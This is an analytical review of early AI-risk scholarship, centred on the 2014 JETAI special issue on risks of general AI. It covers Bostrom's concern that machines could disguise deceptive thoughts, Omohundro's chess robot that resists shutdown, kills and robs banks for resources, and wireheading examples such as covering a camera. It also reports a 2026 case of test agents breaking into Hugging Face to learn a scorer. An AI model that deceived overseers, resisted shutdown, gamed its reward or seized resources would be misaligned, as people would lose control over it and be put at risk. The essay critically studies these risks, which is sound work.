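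Bostrom may have meant something stronger. Danaher pointed out that Bostrom used the idea against several proposals for controlling AI and warned readers not to interpret it too narrowly. Bostrom also doubted that examining a machine's inner workings would solve the problem, because a clever enough machine could disguise its thoughts. He allowed that there might be a short period between when a machine first thinks of deceiving people and when it hides that thought. If machines improve slowly, researchers might catch early attempts at deception while the machines are still bad at it.

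Danaher's more frightening conclusion also does not follow from a possibility alone. He noted that Bostrom's concern with enormous stakes does not require taking an infinitesimal risk seriously, though a risk of 5 or 10 per cent might be enough. Someone who put the risk from a future superintelligence at 5 per cent and the risk from a quiz program at one in a billion would have good reason to worry about the superintelligence and leave the quiz program running.

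## The 2012 Oxford conference and the 2014 JETAI issue: the case for risk and the record of predictions

In December 2012 Bostrom and Müller took the risk argument to people who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). FHI organised their conference on the impacts and risks of AGI (AGI-Impacts), held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December. It ran jointly with the fifth annual conference of the AGI community, whose members thought AI research had become too specialised and wanted to return to its original aim of human-level general intelligence. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial for the resulting journal issue, Müller (2014) thanked the AGI community for proposing the link between the two conferences and reported that the vast majority of the roughly 150 people at its meeting also came to AGI-Impacts.

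These researchers already accepted the argument's first step, that human-level AI was achievable in the foreseeable future. But if the rest of the argument was right, their own work was dangerous.

The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 of them (28 per cent) after double-blind review. The two keynote speakers were Bruce Schneier, a security expert, who argued that security depends on trust, and Omohundro, who spoke about autonomous technology. The 11 papers and both keynotes were eligible for a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI). Müller reviewed the papers that arrived in time and used software to check them for plagiarism. Eight of the accepted papers, about one in five of the original submissions, appeared in 2014. Omohundro's keynote paper appeared with them, and the only review Müller mentions for it is his own.

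Müller dropped the word "impacts" from the title of the issue because most of the submissions were about risks. The call for papers had asked what AGI's impacts on the world would be, without assuming they would be bad. But two of its seven questions were about safety or control, and none was specifically about benefits. The submissions are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought most important.

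### A 3 per cent chance of extinction

Müller argued in the editorial that people can have good reason to study the risks even if they doubt that AGI research will succeed. When the stakes include human extinction, he wrote, a fairly small probability, such as 3 per cent, is enough to justify studying the risks. He compared this to a passenger who learns that a plane has a 3 per cent chance of crashing and so has sufficient reason to get off. He added that most scientific or philosophical research has much less to gain.

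The analogy supports caution better than it supports research. A passenger who gets off the plane avoids the whole risk and loses little. The equivalent for AI would be to stop building it, but no individual can do that alone, and it would mean giving up the benefits. Research is more like inspecting the plane, which helps only if the inspectors can find the faults and someone fixes them.

The value of research therefore depends on how much of the risk it removes. If the chance of extinction is *p*, research removes a fraction *r* of that chance, and *N* people are alive, the expected number of lives saved is *p* × *r* × *N*. With the 2012 population of about seven billion, a *p* of 3 per cent and an *r* of one ten-thousandth, the expected number is 0.03 × 0.0001 × 7 billion, or 21,000 lives. Müller's conclusion holds even if research removes very little of the risk, but it fails if research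 achieves nothing or increases the risk by attracting more people to AGI. Müller wondered whether rigorous work on the subject was possible yet.

The other difficulty is justifying the 3 per cent chance of extinction. We can't estimate it from past cases, as we can the chance of a plane crash, because there has never been a superintelligence. Müller offered the figure only as an example. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion would expect the same research to save 0.0007 lives, so the argument needs some reason to think that the probability is not tiny. Müller cited a survey of experts about when very capable machines might arrive, but the arrival of such machines would not by itself be a catastrophe. In the issue's opening paper, Omohundro tries to explain why it could lead to one.

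### A chess robot that robs banks

In a preprint of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) argued that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems, meaning technologies that make some of their own decisions, such as self-driving vehicles, military drones and rapid financial trading. His slides for a 2014 talk list recent investments as signs of the economic pressure, including Google's $500 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind. He thought designers would want autonomous systems to act approximately rationally, because rational systems better achieve their designers' goals.

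A rational agent in this sense works like Drescher's choice machine. It scores outcomes with a utility function and gets their probabilities from a model of the world, which it updates after observing what happens following each action. Real machines can only approximate this because they cannot consider every outcome.

Omohundro's main example was again the chess robot that resists being unplugged. Its utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a part of the preprint that he posted separately, he added that the robot would have reason to kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also resist being changed to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

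Omohundro argued in the same way that the robot would seek resources. It needs computers to run its chess algorithms, and could use money for chess books and tutors. More of either would bring more wins, so it acquires the subgoals of getting more of both. Omohundro concluded that the goal of winning at chess "motivates harmful activities like breaking into computers and robbing banks". The goal also gives the robot reason to improve its algorithms and eventually to redesign itself completely. He compared the result to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess.

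The step from wanting resources to committing crimes needs more support. Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 games with the computers it has. Stealing computing time would raise this to 15,000, but if the owners catch it, they will switch it off before it wins any. The robot will steal only if its chance of escaping detection is above 10,000/15,000, or two in three. If it could instead reach 14,000 wins by giving chess lessons and renting computers with the money, it would steal only if that chance was above 93 per cent. More computing power is useful to it in every case, but whether it commits a crime depends on its alternatives and on how likely it is to be caught.

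Omohundro partly recognised this. He listed trade among the ways a machine might get resources, and he wanted machines to have cooperative goals and to be subject to laws and enforcement. The example is more worrying if the machine is so capable that it would almost certainly get away with the theft.

Omohundro's argument depends on several assumptions. The robot's utility function must always reward more wins and must not penalise theft or murder. The robot must have a model of plugs, banks and police, although a chess program normally models only chess. Its designers must also build and release it. Omohundro expected competition to make them careless, but a company has a strong commercial reason not to sell a robot that robs its customers. Competition better explains the release if the bad behaviour appears only after the sale, or if the robot's owner profits from it.

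In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined a hacking test during which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. The investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The case shows that agents may break into computers for something as narrow as a passing score, but it cannot show that most goals lead to such behaviour or that these agents were maximising a utility function. The investigators also had incomplete records and relied heavily on AI to analyse them.

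### Proofs and scaffolding

Omohundro did not think ordinary software engineering could make such machines safe. In posts from February 2013, including *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, he gave examples of the damage bugs had already done. An Ariane 5 rocket worth 500 million dollars exploded in 1996 because its software put a number into a space too small to hold it. In Panama, software that miscalculated radiation doses led a cancer institute to over-irradiate 28 patients, at least eight of whom died. These failures were accidental, whereas Omohundro expected a machine with goals of its own to look for weaknesses.

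He proposed using mathematical proof to limit what a system can do. Engineers would first write a precise model of the hardware and programming environment, then prove within that model that a program will always obey certain constraints, whatever its inputs. An early system might provably run only on particular hardware, use only the resources it has been given, shut down under stated conditions, and never improve itself in a way that removes these limits. A chess robot with such limits could still have reason to acquire more computers, but it would be unable to do so.

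A proof about a system is only as reliable as its model of that system. Omohundro cited research in which one program extracted a secret key from an apparently separate program on the same computer, using traces that the second program left in shared hardware. A proof that the two programs could not exchange messages might have overlooked this route. A machine with a reason to escape would search for such gaps, so Omohundro wanted designers to give it goals that favoured obeying its constraints, as well as to prove that it would obey them. Proofs about physical systems are harder still, because a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory, so for these he hoped only to prove that the probability of failure was very low.

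The scaffolding in the strategy's name comes from how ancient builders made stone arches. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so the builders laid the stones over a wooden frame and removed the frame at the end. In Omohundro's plan, the frame is a set of limited systems with proofs of safety. People would use these systems to model human values and forms of government, and to prove that more powerful successors are safe.

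Limits on which hardware a program may use are easy to state in formal language, but harm is much harder to define, and Omohundro wanted the early machines to help define it. They would have to be weak enough for people to prove them safe, yet capable enough to help define safety for a stronger system. The strategy works only if some machines meet both conditions, and Omohundro gave no strong reason to think that any would.

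Omohundro was more realistic about competition between safe and harmful machines. Anyone with the design of a powerful machine could make it harmful by changing its utility function. Safe machines would need more resources to keep up, because harmful ones would not spend any on staying within limits. Omohundro compared harmful machines to forest fires, which are easiest to stop early, and suggested that stopping them might require pervasive surveillance. He hoped that intelligent systems could monitor for precisely defined dangers and provably keep everything else private.

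He still defended the approach a decade later. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI and expected AI to make the proofs practical soon. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) places their proposal in a family of approaches that combine a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Replying to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a critical LessWrong post, Omohundro agreed that few people use formal methods yet and that this is some evidence of big obstacles.

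The 2014 paper reached far more readers than the rest of the issue. Its publisher made it free to read and issued a press release about chess robots and "judgment day". Later that month, Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, wrote that it had become the most downloaded paper ever in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI). By June 2015 it had 17,559 views on the journal's website, 82 per cent of the total for the issue's nine papers. The same page listed only two citations, so its early success was mostly with the press and the public.

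### How to take a prediction apart

Omohundro's paper is a prediction about machines that do not exist yet. The next paper in the issue, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), examines how far people should trust such predictions, including one of Omohundro's claims. It counts any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to organise the conference, and Sotala worked on the paper while he was a researcher at MIRI. According to *AI prediction case study 1*, they wanted to get comments on LessWrong before submitting the paper, but the deadline was too close. The journal accepted the paper four weeks after receiving it and published it online a year later.

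They sorted predictions into four types:

- A timeline or outcome prediction gives a date for an achievement, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- A scenario describes what will happen under certain conditions. For example, if human-level AI is cheap and easy to copy, many people will lose their jobs.
- A plan describes a way to achieve something, such as building an AI by scanning and simulating a brain.
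- An issue or metastatement is a claim about an obstacle or about AI in general, such as the claim that most AIs would have dangerous drives.

They also asked what supports each prediction, which might be a model of causes, a trend that continues for unknown reasons, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or somebody's judgement alone. Many predictions mix these. For example, someone who uses the growth of computing power to forecast a date for AI must also judge how much computing power AI needs.

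Armstrong and colleagues assessed a prediction by first looking for a version that evidence could contradict and then for its hidden assumptions. They applied this method to the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem that machines cannot match human minds. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to do arithmetic contains a true sentence it cannot prove, and Lucas thought people could see the truth of such sentences. Armstrong and colleagues extracted the much weaker prediction that advanced AIs will have trouble with self-reference. They also found a hidden assumption that a real computer program behaves like an ideal reasoner who knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

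Armstrong and colleagues also tested patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. Hanson had used the timing of past revolutions, such as those in farming and industry, to predict the next one. Armstrong and colleagues thought these revolutions could easily have happened at other times, for example if Europe had had less coal, so the pattern looked accidental. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed harder to disrupt. This test helps find disagreements, but its results depend on opinions about what would have happened, which are also hard to check.

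### The record of timeline forecasts

Armstrong and colleagues expected predictions of AI's arrival date to be poor. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at tasks when they repeat them and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades and get only one result.

Data collected by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI supported them. The data covered 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. If the dates followed a bell curve, about a third would be more than 25 years from the average. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those that could still come true.

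More than a third of the forecasters expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they wrote. If people in both 1960 and 2010 say AI is about 20 years away, the forecast probably reflects their habits more than the state of the technology. The pattern does not show that AI is far away, since someone who always predicts it in 20 years may eventually be right.

Despite these figures, experts may still be better forecasters than other people. Two groups' forecasts can be equally scattered while one group's are closer to the truth on average, and nobody could measure that until AI arrived. The collection also includes only people who chose to publish a prediction, and they may be more confident than their colleagues. But the forecasts disagree so much that most of them must be wrong by many years. Müller cited experts' estimates in his editorial and referred readers to this paper on whether to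 trust them.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to five well-known cases. The oldest was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Its four organisers thought that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought this forecast should have seemed the most reliable available, because the organisers had built or designed computers, broken the problem into parts and solved difficult problems before. But every task proved much harder than the organisers expected.

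Armstrong and colleagues argued that the organisers had mistaken their own familiarity with ideas such as language for an understanding of how to program them. Their verdict is a little harsh, since the proposal promised an advance, not a complete solution. They also wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks, but one of them, using language, has since been completed.

Dreyfus had much less reason to expect success. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and AI*, he predicted that optimism in the field would fade and that computers would struggle with context and ambiguous language. Armstrong and colleagues called these predictions astoundingly prescient for an outsider with no technical background in AI. They thought he was often right for the right reasons, but went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limits. By 2014 computers could beat any human at chess, win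 the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages well enough for readers to understand them.

Readers cannot draw a rule about whom to believe from comparing Dreyfus with the Dartmouth researchers. A reader in 1965 had good reasons to trust the computer scientists over Dreyfus, but would have been wrong. Trusting confident outsiders instead would not help, because most of them are wrong too. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the computer scientists should have been less certain and should have watched for the cycle of excitement and disappointment that Dreyfus described.

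Searle's Chinese room is an odd source of predictions, because Searle explicitly allowed that a machine without understanding might behave exactly like a person. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extracted three predictions from the views around his argument. The first was that progress in the philosophy of meaning would help people design AI, the second was that programs manipulating symbols with names such as "block" and "red" would fail, and the third was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one using ordinary programs. They judged the first two correct and thought it too early to judge the third.

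The evidence supports only the prediction about symbols. Researchers did move away from symbolic programs, but this does not show that philosophy helped them find something better. The prediction about brain-like components has not held up well so far. Today's most capable systems are artificial neural networks, whose design is partly inspired by the brain, but they run as software on digital computers, so Searle would have counted them as programs.

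The test of Kurzweil was the most systematic. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 assessments:

| Assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
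| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought it impressive that 42 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions were true or weakly true, since many were specific. But they did not compare him with other forecasters, so it is hard to know how impressive the score is. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). Armstrong and colleagues took the gap between these scores and theirs as a sign that he did not learn well from his mistakes, so they trusted his use of trends in computing more than his personal judgement. They dismissed his "Law of Accelerating Returns", which extends the same pattern to the evolution of life, as a literary device.

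### The verdict on Omohundro

Armstrong and colleagues' last case was Omohundro's earlier paper on AI drives, which uses the same chess robot example. They separated a weak claim, that an AI with an ordinary goal could develop the drives, from a strong claim, that it very probably would. They thought the weak claim was almost certainly true, because each step from playing chess to acquiring power helps the robot win. The strong claim needs further assumptions.

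Humans are an obvious problem for the strong claim, because many people do not try to become more rational and many turn down powerful careers. If an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, some AIs might lack the drives too. Omohundro would have to explain why most superintelligent machines would differ from those people, or why those people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

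Omohundro bases his expectation that machines will become rational on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can be led into giving something up for nothing. Suppose a robot prefers chess set A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one pound for each swap to a set it prefers. If it starts with A and swaps to C, then to B, then back to A, it has paid three pounds and has the set it started with. A robot that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent.

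Armstrong and colleagues replied that the reason may be weak. People are inconsistent too, but they rarely lose money this way repeatedly, because they notice and stop. Becoming a strict maximiser also has drawbacks, since such an agent sacrifices everything its utility function leaves out. A machine that did not fully understand its own values might sensibly refuse to write them down once and for all. Groups of machines might also agree not to become strict maximisers so they could live together.

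These objections are about machines that start out irrational and change themselves. They have less force against Omohundro's 2014 paper, in which he says that designers will make machines approximately rational from the start. But Armstrong and colleagues also argued that describing a machine as maximising utility predicts very little, since any sequence of choices fits some utility function. The dangerous predictions come from assuming that the function is simple, like the chess robot's. This objection applies to both papers.

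They still thought Omohundro's model was useful, just as supply and demand curves are useful to economists, who know that real buyers and sellers are more complicated. A designer who thinks a machine is safe can explain where the machine departs from the model. This is a good defence of the model as a warning, but not of Omohundro's statement that the chess robot "will become a killer".

Armstrong and colleagues also argued for taking the danger seriously because critics had repeatedly proposed easy solutions and defenders had found a flaw in every one. This is some evidence that easy solutions do not work, but it is weaker than it sounds. Some of the proposals came from question sessions at conferences, and Armstrong and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the defenders, judged who had won.

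### Ted Goertzel's forecast

The sociologist Ted Goertzel, who had defended *Singularity Hypotheses* against its sceptics, made his own forecast in *The Path to More General Artificial Intelligence*. According to Müller's editorial, Goertzel thought most progress so far had come from narrow AI, which does one kind of task. He expected progress over at least the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years, to depend increasingly on contributions from strong AI, a term Müller contrasts with narrow AI.

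The ten years ended in 2024, and on one reading Goertzel was right, because AI has become much more general. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about law, whereas in 2014 each of these tasks usually needed its own program. On another reading he was mostly wrong, because the methods behind these models came largely from work on narrow tasks, such as translation and predicting the next word in a text, and much less from the AGI community's designs for whole artificial minds.

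The forecast is hard to score by the standards of Armstrong and colleagues because it does not specify how much progress would count as depending on strong AI. A testable version might have stated whether a general or a specialised system would be better at a particular task in 2024. The longer, 25-year period ends in 2039.

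## Proposals for safe AI and their critics in the 2014 issue and the 2016 book

The other six papers in the JETAI issue are mostly about giving a general AI good goals. Several concern its utility function, which scores outcomes to guide its choices. Miles Brundage, a researcher on technology policy, doubted that giving machines good values would be enough, and his doubts apply to most of the other proposals.

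### Brundage on the limits of machine ethics

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) argued that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. He attributed this to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any machine, and the complexity of the world. He also argued that machine ethics would not ensure good social outcomes even if engineers solved all its technical problems.

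A programmer who wants to build a moral machine needs a definite account of right and wrong, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Yampolskiy had already complained that people disagree about morality, but one person's convictions can also conflict. Suppose a hospital's machine has promised its last dose of a drug to one patient when a sicker patient arrives. If the machine always puts promises first, it will someday let a person die to keep a trivial promise, but no patient can rely on its promises if it always treats the sickest first. Most people would want something in between, but nobody has written a complete rule for finding it, and under any rule some choices would sacrifice something important.

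A machine could learn from human judgements instead of written rules, but somebody would still have to choose which humans it learns from. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, make this point about tests meant to measure how ethical an AI system is. They hold that values are relative, so researchers have to state which values they mean and whose they are. A reader who believes in objective moral truth will reject that premise, but people who disagree about what is morally true still have to decide whose view to build into the machine.

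Computing power limits even a machine with the right moral theory. Suppose it judges actions by their consequences, has ten options at every step and looks twenty steps ahead. It would have 10²⁰ sequences to compare, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion a second. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only three steps further in the same time. The machine therefore has to take shortcuts, such as ignoring unlikely outcomes, and a shortcut that usually works may miss an important case. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) analysed whole moral theories in this way, asking what kinds of moral machine are possible given the limits of computers.

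This is a good argument against perfect moral calculation, but people make tolerable moral decisions without comparing 10²⁰ sequences, and a machine might do as well with similar shortcuts. The limit matters more if the goal is a machine much more reliable than a person.

The third difficulty is that a machine can reason well from false information. A robot that never knowingly helps thieves will still help one take a car if it believes he owns it. Briggs used a simple task to make a similar point in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. Most work in machine ethics had concerned choosing the right action once the moral problem was clearly stated. Briggs argued that people can deceive a machine that does this perfectly, so it also needs sophisticated mental abilities to avoid acting unethically.

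No safety measure guarantees success, so the importance of Brundage's first claim depends on how much harm a single failure could do. If a bank's machine makes a million decisions a day and 99.99 per cent are acceptable, 100 are bad, but the bank can find and reverse many of them. A single irreversible mistake by a superintelligence might be enough to cause a disaster. The lack of a guarantee is therefore a minor problem for a machine ethicist who works on near-term systems, but a serious one for someone who hopes to make a superintelligence safe by giving it good values.

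The claim about social outcomes would hold even if no machine ever made a mistake. If a thousand haulage firms replaced their drivers with safe, honest and law-abiding trucks, a great many drivers would lose their jobs at once. Whether this is a good outcome depends on taxes, pensions and retraining, which the trucks' behaviour does not determine. Somebody could also buy a well-behaved machine and remove the part that makes it behave well, a problem Omohundro had raised too.

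A superintelligence with excellent values might be powerful enough to solve these problems itself. But people would then have handed their political decisions to a machine, and they disagree about whether that would be good. Machine ethics looks easier to defend as one safeguard alongside law, inspection and the ability to switch machines off.

### Satisfying the function without doing the task

Yampolskiy's paper starts at a later stage, when designers are choosing a utility function and want the machine to pursue it as they intend. According to Müller's summary in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Yampolskiy investigated how to keep machines from finding simple but counterproductive ways to satisfy themselves.

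A cleaning robot might get one point for every minute its camera sees no dirt. It would earn about 50 points an hour by cleaning and 60 by hanging a cloth over the camera. A robot that plans poorly will never think of the cloth, so in this case better planning makes the robot less useful. People often call the extreme version of this "wireheading", by analogy with a person who has an electrode wired to the brain's pleasure centre and loses interest in everything else.

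The obvious fix is to score the robot on the dirt in the room instead of the picture from the camera. A robot that can predict the effects of its actions can then predict that covering the camera with a cloth would leave the dirt in place and not improve its score. By Bostrom's reasoning about final goals, the robot would also not rewrite its own utility function, because the room would end up dirtier. But its designers now have to define dirt in terms of the robot's model of the world, and the robot may find gaps in the definition. It might lock everyone out because people bring in dirt on their shoes.

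A robot with a cloth over its camera is less harmless than it sounds if its goal is to keep a high score for as long as possible, because it then has a reason to stop anyone who might remove the cloth. Otherwise, the danger would be small if every badly designed machine ended up this way. Securing a utility function also assumes that the machine has one, in a form its designers can identify and protect.

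### Goertzel's GOLEM

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher prominent in the AGI community, proposed a design for a machine that could radically improve itself. He called it GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. A meta-architecture is a framework that governs how the rest of a system works and changes. Goertzel argued that GOLEM may be able to keep its initial, benevolent goals as it learns and becomes more intelligent.

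A self-improving machine needs a framework like this because a change that improves its abilities can also alter its goals. For instance, the machine might simplify its planning software to make it faster and remove a check that kept it from harming people. One way to prevent this is to score every proposed version against the original goals before it replaces the current one.

The scoring then has to be extremely accurate. Suppose the machine considers 10,000 new versions, of which ten would serve its goals better. If the test passes all ten and wrongly passes 1 per cent of the others, it passes about 110 versions, and only one in eleven is a real improvement. Searching through more versions does not help if the extra ones are mostly bad. The versions that matter most are also cleverer than the machine judging them.

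GOLEM also depends on its initial goals being good. If the designers made a mistake in choosing them, the machine will reliably preserve the mistake. Goertzel's design therefore addresses the worry that good goals will drift, but leaves open how designers would find good goals.

### Learning values in AIXI

Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov wanted the machine to learn its goals. They worked with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that gets as much reward as possible in an environment it knows nothing about at the start. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, treats shorter programs as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In simplified form, it picks the action *a* that gives the highest value of

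Σ 2^(−*l*(*q*)) × *V*(*a*, *q*)

where the sum covers every program *q* that fits the observations, *l*(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and *V*(*a*, *q*) is the most reward the agent could get after *a* if *q* describes the world.

For example, suppose that only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times (2²) as much weight, so AIXI treats it as 80 per cent likely. If action A brings a reward of 10 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, its expected reward is 8. If action B brings 6 under the shorter program and 20 under the longer one, its expected reward is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20, or 8.8, so AIXI picks B. No real computer can run AIXI because there are infinitely many programs to consider, but researchers use it to study what an extremely capable learner would do.

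Potapov and Rodionov argued in the 2013 preprint of their paper *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI would be unsafe whatever reward people gave it. If people reward it for making them happy, it may get more reward by seizing the reward channel or forcing people to smile than by making anyone happy. They concluded that a safe agent should not value rewards in themselves, but should use early rewards only as clues to which states of the world are good, and then value those states directly.

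AIXI models the world with whatever programs fit its observations, and those programs may contain nothing that corresponds to a happy person. Potapov and Rodionov therefore proposed an agent that builds its model in levels. The lowest level describes short stretches of observation, and each higher level describes patterns in the level below. The agent learns from rewards which low-level states are good and keeps those values fixed. Its teachers can then stop giving rewards. When it does something wrong, they put it in a state it already dislikes, and it forms more abstract values from such experiences. Potapov and Rodionov compared this process to bringing up a child.

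Another AGI researcher, Bill Hibbard, had proposed that a machine should first safely learn a model of the world and of people's values, and only then act on it. Potapov and Rodionov thought these two stages could not be separated, partly because new people with unknown values keep being born. They also thought that an infant AGI was no threat, since it cannot plan to seize resources before it has a model of the world that includes them. This is reassuring only if the machine's values mature at least as fast as its abilities, because a machine that learned about computers and money first would be dangerous until it learned what people care about.

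Potapov and Rodionov tested the simplest part of the idea in a small simulated environment. An agent starts in one state, passes through ten levels of five states each, and returns to the start. Every move brings a random reward between 0 and 1, which stands for bodily pleasure. One state on the last level is dangerous, and the action there brings a "social" penalty of 100. After training, they saved the values the agent had learned, changed all the bodily rewards, and compared three agents. One still received the penalty. The other two no longer did, but one of them added the saved values to its rewards. The table gives the percentage of bad states they reported for three versions of the environment.

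| Environment | Penalty continues | Penalty stops | Penalty stops, saved values kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moves have fixed results | 2.1 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| Moves have random results | 9.2 | 78.4 | 8.9 |
| Random results, regular layout | 3.1 | 60.0 | 2.1 |

The agent with saved values did about as well as the one that people kept correcting. But the danger stayed in the same place, and the agent had already encountered it in training. The hard case is a danger that a machine first encounters after the teaching has stopped. The agents also could not interfere with their own rewards, so the experiment did not test the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

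Potapov and Rodionov also wanted a machine to learn values from "mature" agents, including people, without any special rewards. The machine would first have to detect that another agent existed. They compared how many bits it took to describe an agent's history with and without a second agent in the model. The one-agent description was shorter at first because a two-agent model takes more bits to specify. After enough observations, the two-agent description became much shorter because it explained events that otherwise looked random. This shows that the history contains evidence of the second agent, though they did not study how an agent would find the right model.

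To learn what the second agent wants, the first one repeats the same action in a state for a while and counts how often the state comes up. If the second agent likes the result, it will steer back to that state more often. In the experiments, the second agent received almost as much reward when the first one relied on these counts as when the first one saw the second's rewards directly. The first agent's own rewards fell, which Potapov and Rodionov accepted as a consequence of empathy.

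How often someone returns to a state is a poor guide to human values. A smoker who wants to quit returns to cigarettes many times a day, and a commuter returns to the same traffic jam. Potapov and Rodionov assumed at first that the other agents have perfect values, which people do not, and they left open how to combine the values of people who disagree. They also wondered whether their agent might come to regard the universe as an agent and adopt its goals, and whether that would be safe. They admitted that nobody can prove the approach safe, so their conclusion that learned true values ensure safe actions is too strong.

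### Kornai's argument from rational agency

András Kornai, a computer scientist and linguist in Budapest, thought a machine might not need to be given moral values at all. He based his proposal on an argument from Alan Gewirth's moral philosophy of 1978, which is about any agent that acts voluntarily for purposes and can reason about what it does. Put in the first person, the argument runs roughly as follows:

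1. I act voluntarily for purposes I have chosen, so I regard those purposes as good.
2. I cannot achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. I must therefore regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
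6. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground, so I must grant them the same right.

Gewirth called the result the principle of generic consistency, which requires agents to respect others' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. An agent that rejects the principle contradicts itself, because it denies others a right that it claims for itself on grounds they share. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, argued that any future AGI will be able to act with purpose and reason about its actions, so Gewirth's argument will apply to it. If Gewirth's argument is valid, the AGI has to behave morally towards people.

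Step 4 is the most disputed. Needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player may need her queen to win, but her opponent does nothing wrong by taking it. The pi machine could likewise regard its survival as necessary and do everything it can to stop people from switching it off, without ever thinking that they ought not to try. It would then claim no right that it could extend to anyone else. Defenders of Gewirth reply that an agent cannot consistently care about its purposes and accept that others may make them impossible. But the chess player cares about winning and still accepts that her opponent may make it impossible.

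Müller (2016) pointed out in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the six steps, if they all hold, conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because enough rationality would then bring moral conduct with it. The conflict is limited. Gewirth's principle restricts what an agent may do to others, and a machine could obey it and still want nothing except digits of pi. Kornai claimed only to stave off some of the worst consequences of orthogonality. His argument would rule out a highly rational machine that kills people to get more computers.

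Kornai wanted a guarantee as firm as a mathematical theorem, such as the proof that no machine can square a circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or utility function. He also liked mathematical limits because a rough one is often enough. For example, a crude estimate shows that a computer comparing a billion selections a second would take more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds to find the best 500 books to keep out of 1,000, so the method can be ruled out without an exact figure.

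Kornai thought that no physical mechanism could guarantee safety from an existential threat. By his estimate, such safety allows at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas the best measurements in physics are accurate to about one part in 10¹². The comparison is doubtful, because a safety mechanism does not have to depend on one measurement. If six independent locks each failed once in 10¹² tries, all six would fail together once in 10⁷². A stronger argument would be that the locks are not independent when an intelligent machine is trying to open all of them.

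Kornai wanted to avoid long proofs because even mathematical proofs can contain errors. He imagined offering mathematicians a bet on a famous proof in group theory, which is scattered over 20,000 pages of papers. Each would receive $100 if the proof was free of errors and be killed immediately if it was not. He expected few to accept, though he thought most people who know the proof of a simple theorem would gladly bet their lives on it. He planned to turn Gewirth's argument into a proof that a computer can check step by step.

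Even a perfect proof would not make a machine obey the principle. Squaring the circle is impossible for any machine, but a machine that contradicts itself can still harm people. Kornai acknowledged this, writing that the pain of contradiction is relatively mild and that agents live with self-contradiction all the time. He also worried that machines might not recognise people as agents worth protecting, since people so often disregard the principle themselves. He could even imagine machines that thought it morally best to remove all of humanity except one "Noah" family and start again.

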